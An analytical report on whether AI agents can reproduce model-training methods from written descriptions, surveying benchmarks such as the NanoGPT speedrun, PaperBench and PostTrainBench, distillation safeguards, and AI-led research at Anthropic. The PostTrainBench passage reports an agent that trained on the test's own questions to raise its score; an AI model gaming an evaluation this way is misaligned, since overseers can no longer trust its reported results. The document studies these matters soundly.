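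In the simplified calculation, losing a fourfold saving would lengthen the lag from four months to ten. A lag grows by at most a day each day, so those six extra months would take at least six months to appear. The lag should grow most in coding, software tool use and long tasks, which Anthropic says the distillers mainly targeted, and least in factual recall. It should also grow more for the accused companies than for others, such as Meituan or Amazon. If every follower fell behind at once, a chip shortage or an advance by the leaders would be a more likely cause.

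Unchanged lags would be harder to interpret. They might mean that the followers never depended much on distillation, or that the safeguards left enough to learn from, as Anthropic's result with summarised reasoning suggests. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that some defences look effective straight after distillation but fail once the student gets further training. In OpenAI's tests, by contrast, students that had learned from exact reasoning stayed ahead after a small amount of reinforcement learning. The followers might also have turned to a less protected teacher. Anthropic says that Zhipu did this when safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model spoiled an attempt to copy the model's cybersecurity skills.

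If the lags do grow, how long the increase lasts will be better evidence about tacit skill than its initial size. A company that falls behind and recovers within a few months, using its own examples and graders, either already had the necessary know-how or could learn it quickly. If several well-funded companies with enough chips remained further behind through two or three generations of models, that would suggest their access to American models had been substituting for know-how their engineers lacked.

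## Tests of whether AI agents can reproduce training methods from written descriptions

Some of the companies that Anthropic accused of distillation also used Claude to write training software and monitor runs. An agent is a model that runs programs and acts on the results by itself. Agents make possible an experiment that is hard to do with people. A researcher gives an agent a written account of a training method and some computing time, but no access to an expert. If the agent reproduces the result, personal contact with an expert was not essential. Running the same agent without the account shows how much the account contributed.

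The main flaw in these tests is that developers train language models on much of what people have published about training, including papers, code and forum arguments, so an agent may succeed because of what its model learned earlier. Comparing runs with and without the description only partly solves this. The model has already learned some of the description's contents, so the comparison probably understates how much the description would help a real beginner.

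Failures are also ambiguous, because they may not come from gaps in the paper. *ReproBAIT* (2026) tested whether agents could rebuild AI tools used in biology. Given the same paper for one tool, Kimi K3 scored 71.9% when it worked through a simple control program and 0.0% through Claude Code, where faulty commands probably caused the failure.

### The speedrun and PaperBench

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on one machine with eight chips. The model has 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. According to METR (2026), 36 people set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time from 45 to 1.43 minutes.

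Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of the early records into tests. An agent received the program behind one record and had to match the next record's speed. It worked either with no hint or with some combination of three: pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-ordinary language), a description in prose, and a short imitation of a research paper. The score was:

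share of speed-up recovered = (old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record)

If the old record was 10 minutes, the new one 8 and the agent's time 9.2, the agent recovered 40% of the speed-up.

Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. The best result, 46%, came from OpenAI's o3-mini with all three hints. With pseudocode alone, o3-mini scored 40% to 43%, depending on how it searched for solutions. The imitation paper, which was the hint closest to what laboratories publish, helped little, and o3-mini scored only 12% to 25% with it alone. All three hints described the same change, so the scores differed because of how much work the agent still had to do to turn each description into a running program.

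The models sometimes did worse when given more written guidance. DeepSeek-R1 generally scored lower with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and wrote faulty code. One record depended on a software module that may have been too new to appear in the models' training data, and adding a guide to the module lowered both models' scores. When o3-mini had to build each record on its own earlier work, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third.

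In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code, and graded the attempts against 8,316 requirements. The best agent in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, met 21.0% of the requirements by weight. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhD students and graduates reached 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts at each paper, while o1 reached 26.6%. The model was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour.

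For each paper, the researchers also had to prepare a supplement with clarifications from its authors, so even papers among the best at a leading conference left some things unclear. Because the authors could supply these clarifications in writing when asked, the missing knowledge was undisclosed rather than tacit.

### Post-training with one chip and ten hours

Newer tests have agents carry out a whole stage of training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small pretrained model, one H100 chip, ten hours and web access, but no starter code, data or settings. The agent had to raise the model's score on one of seven benchmarks. Pairing each of four pretrained models with each benchmark made 28 tasks.

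The untrained models averaged 7.5%, the best agent's models 23.2%, and the versions post-trained by the models' own developers 51.1%. A later version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. Much of the early gain takes little skill. Untrained models often fail because they give answers in the wrong format, and showing them a few worked examples raised their average to 18.1%. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, because the method for fixing the format problem is widely described on the web and therefore in the agents' own training text.

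Agents beat the official models on a few narrow tasks. One trained Google's Gemma model to 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own general-purpose version. In other attempts, the same agent had trained on the test's own questions. When a judging program detected this, it replaced the attempt's score with the untrained model's, but it may have missed some cases.

By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 36.2% working in the company's standard coding program, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026). The paper describes a system that scored 39.0% using Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2, compared with 31.7% for the same model in Claude Code. The system's developers summarised more than 300 training papers in a searchable library. A planning agent picks promising methods from the library, and the system then changes one part of the training recipe at a time.

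Another system, AutoTrainess, builds human expertise into the software. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes how AutoTrainess guides an agent through planning, data preparation, training and evaluation. With GPT-5.4, it scored 26.9%, compared with 19.0% for the same model in OpenAI's program. Most of the gain came from the tool-use test, where the score rose from 24% to 97%, though the score for creative writing fell.

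Together with *ReproBAIT*, these systems give four comparisons of agents with and without written help.

| Test | Help supplied | Score without it (%) | Score with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun, o3-mini | Three descriptions of the change | Under 20 | 46 |
| Post-training, GPT-5.4 | Human expertise built into software | 19.0 | 26.9 |
| Post-training, GLM-5.2 | Planning from a library of papers | 32.5 | 37.8 |
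| Rebuilding a protein-design tool, four agents | The full paper instead of its abstract | 84.5 | 92.2 |

The percentages measure different things, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable. In the last row, even agents that had only the abstract rebuilt most of the tool, ProteinMPNN. It has been public since 2022, and the models had probably already learned a good deal about it. On *ReproBAIT*'s other two tasks, giving agents the full paper made no clear difference.

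The library result comes from one small pretrained model, and the developers removed the planning step along with the papers, so it is unclear which mattered more. Agents in this test can usually search the web for papers anyway. The library may have helped mainly by making the agent consider methods it would otherwise have ignored. GLM-5.2 changed its basic strategy in 37.5% of cases with the full system, while Claude Code did so in 9.5%.

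Papers also tend to leave out what failed. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) compared agents that had only a paper with agents that also had a record of the research, including its dead ends. The agents with the record made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks. On one task, they scored after 11 minutes, compared with 37 for the agent with only the paper. On another, the agent with only the paper tried a method that the record lists as a dead end, gave up, and tried it again more than five hours later. But the agents with the record finished behind on two tasks, including one where they tried every alternative the record named without finding anything better.

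### What separates good agents from bad ones

The firm Prime Intellect tested how well agents do without a written description. It used a version of the speedrun in which competitors try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps and may change only the optimiser and related settings.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a first experiment in which agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 could read the human competitors' latest submissions. The agents made about 10,000 runs and reduced the number of training steps to 2,930, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. They relied heavily on the human submissions, and they could not improve on the baseline when the rules required new ideas.

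For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, the firm cut off the internet and tested 18 models. They started from 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in just under nine days:

(3,290 − 2,726) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600) = 82% of the gap

Claude Opus 5 closed 54% of the gap, Kimi K3 52% and GLM-5.2 20%. Most of these figures are the best of at least three attempts, and two attempts with the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, or 8% of the gap. Another company, Intology, ran a similar test in which agents had under three days and recovered less than a tenth of five months of human progress.

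Almost every model found the same useful ideas, all close to published methods, but the models differed in how they ran experiments. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one poor run, or attributed a failure to the idea when the cause was a bug in their own code. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments with different random seeds and retried old failures whenever the recipe changed. This looks like the judgement that experienced engineers claim to have, but some of it can be written down. When *TrainExplorer* forced GLM-5.2 to change one thing at a time, the model's score rose from 34.2% to 37.8%.

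A model may be able to write down skills that experts cannot explain. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 320 conversations in which a pupil makes a mathematics error, each with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's. GPT-4o turned the experts' behaviour into written steps. People with no experience of teaching mathematics then answered pupils, some using these steps and others using a guide based on interviews with expert tutors. GPT-4o's steps narrowed the gap between novices and experts by about half a point more than the guide did, on a ten-point scale. But the clear gain was in how caring the replies sounded rather than how useful they were, and GPT-4o did the main scoring. A laboratory's training logs could serve as similar records of expert behaviour, but judging a decision in a training run takes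 far longer than judging a tutor's reply.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" here means that Claude directed the work under human supervision. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it does not measure how well Claude would manage a large training run.

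Other figures from the company suggest a smaller change. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company has also tested judgement more directly, by checking whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives scores of 51% for November 2025 and 64% for April 2026. The test probably overstates Claude's judgement somewhat, because difficult points may be where a person's choice is easiest to beat.

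### Whether agents help newcomers or leaders more

This evidence could mean that agents spread training skill. A newcomer who cannot hire an experienced engineer can rent or download an agent that draws on years of published know-how. The post-training results are consistent with this, since GLM-5.2 with a library of papers beat a stronger closed model working without one. Small teams might benefit most, because agents are better value than people below a certain budget. METR (2026) proposes measuring agents by this threshold, and estimates that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

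Agents may instead widen the leaders' advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models than they sell, and they have far more chips than their followers on which those models can run experiments. They can also train agents on their private records of successes and failures. The RSI-Dojo project is already training models on practice attempts at post-training, so that the models learn the skill themselves and do not need written instructions. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI improves itself at a pace limited only by computing power. In that scenario, a follower with the same papers but fewer chips would keep falling behind.

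Both effects could occur together, with beginners improving while the leaders improve faster. Prime Intellect's results suggest something like this. Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, did better than several closed models, but Fable 5 was well ahead of it. The balance between the two effects depends heavily on how long the best agents stay private. If a company uses an agent for six months before releasing it, rivals get the skill six months late, and if the company never releases it, they may have to develop the skill themselves.

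### From eight chips to thousands

METR warns that what matters in training a model with 124 million parameters probably differs greatly from what matters above 100 billion. Some discoveries do carry over. Zhao and colleagues report that Muon, an optimiser invented for the speedrun, later helped with much larger models. But each training run in these tests used at most eight chips, and no agent had to track down bad network wiring or decide whether to restart a run that had already taken weeks.

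Agents in the speedrun could also settle most doubts by trying again, because each run used little compute. In Prime Intellect's first experiment, 10,000 runs took about 14,000 chip-hours, or 1.4 each. Meta's OPT-175B run occupied 992 chips for 63 days, which is 1.5 million chip-hours, about a million times as much as one of the agents' runs. Meta's engineers had to make their decisions during the only full-size run they had.
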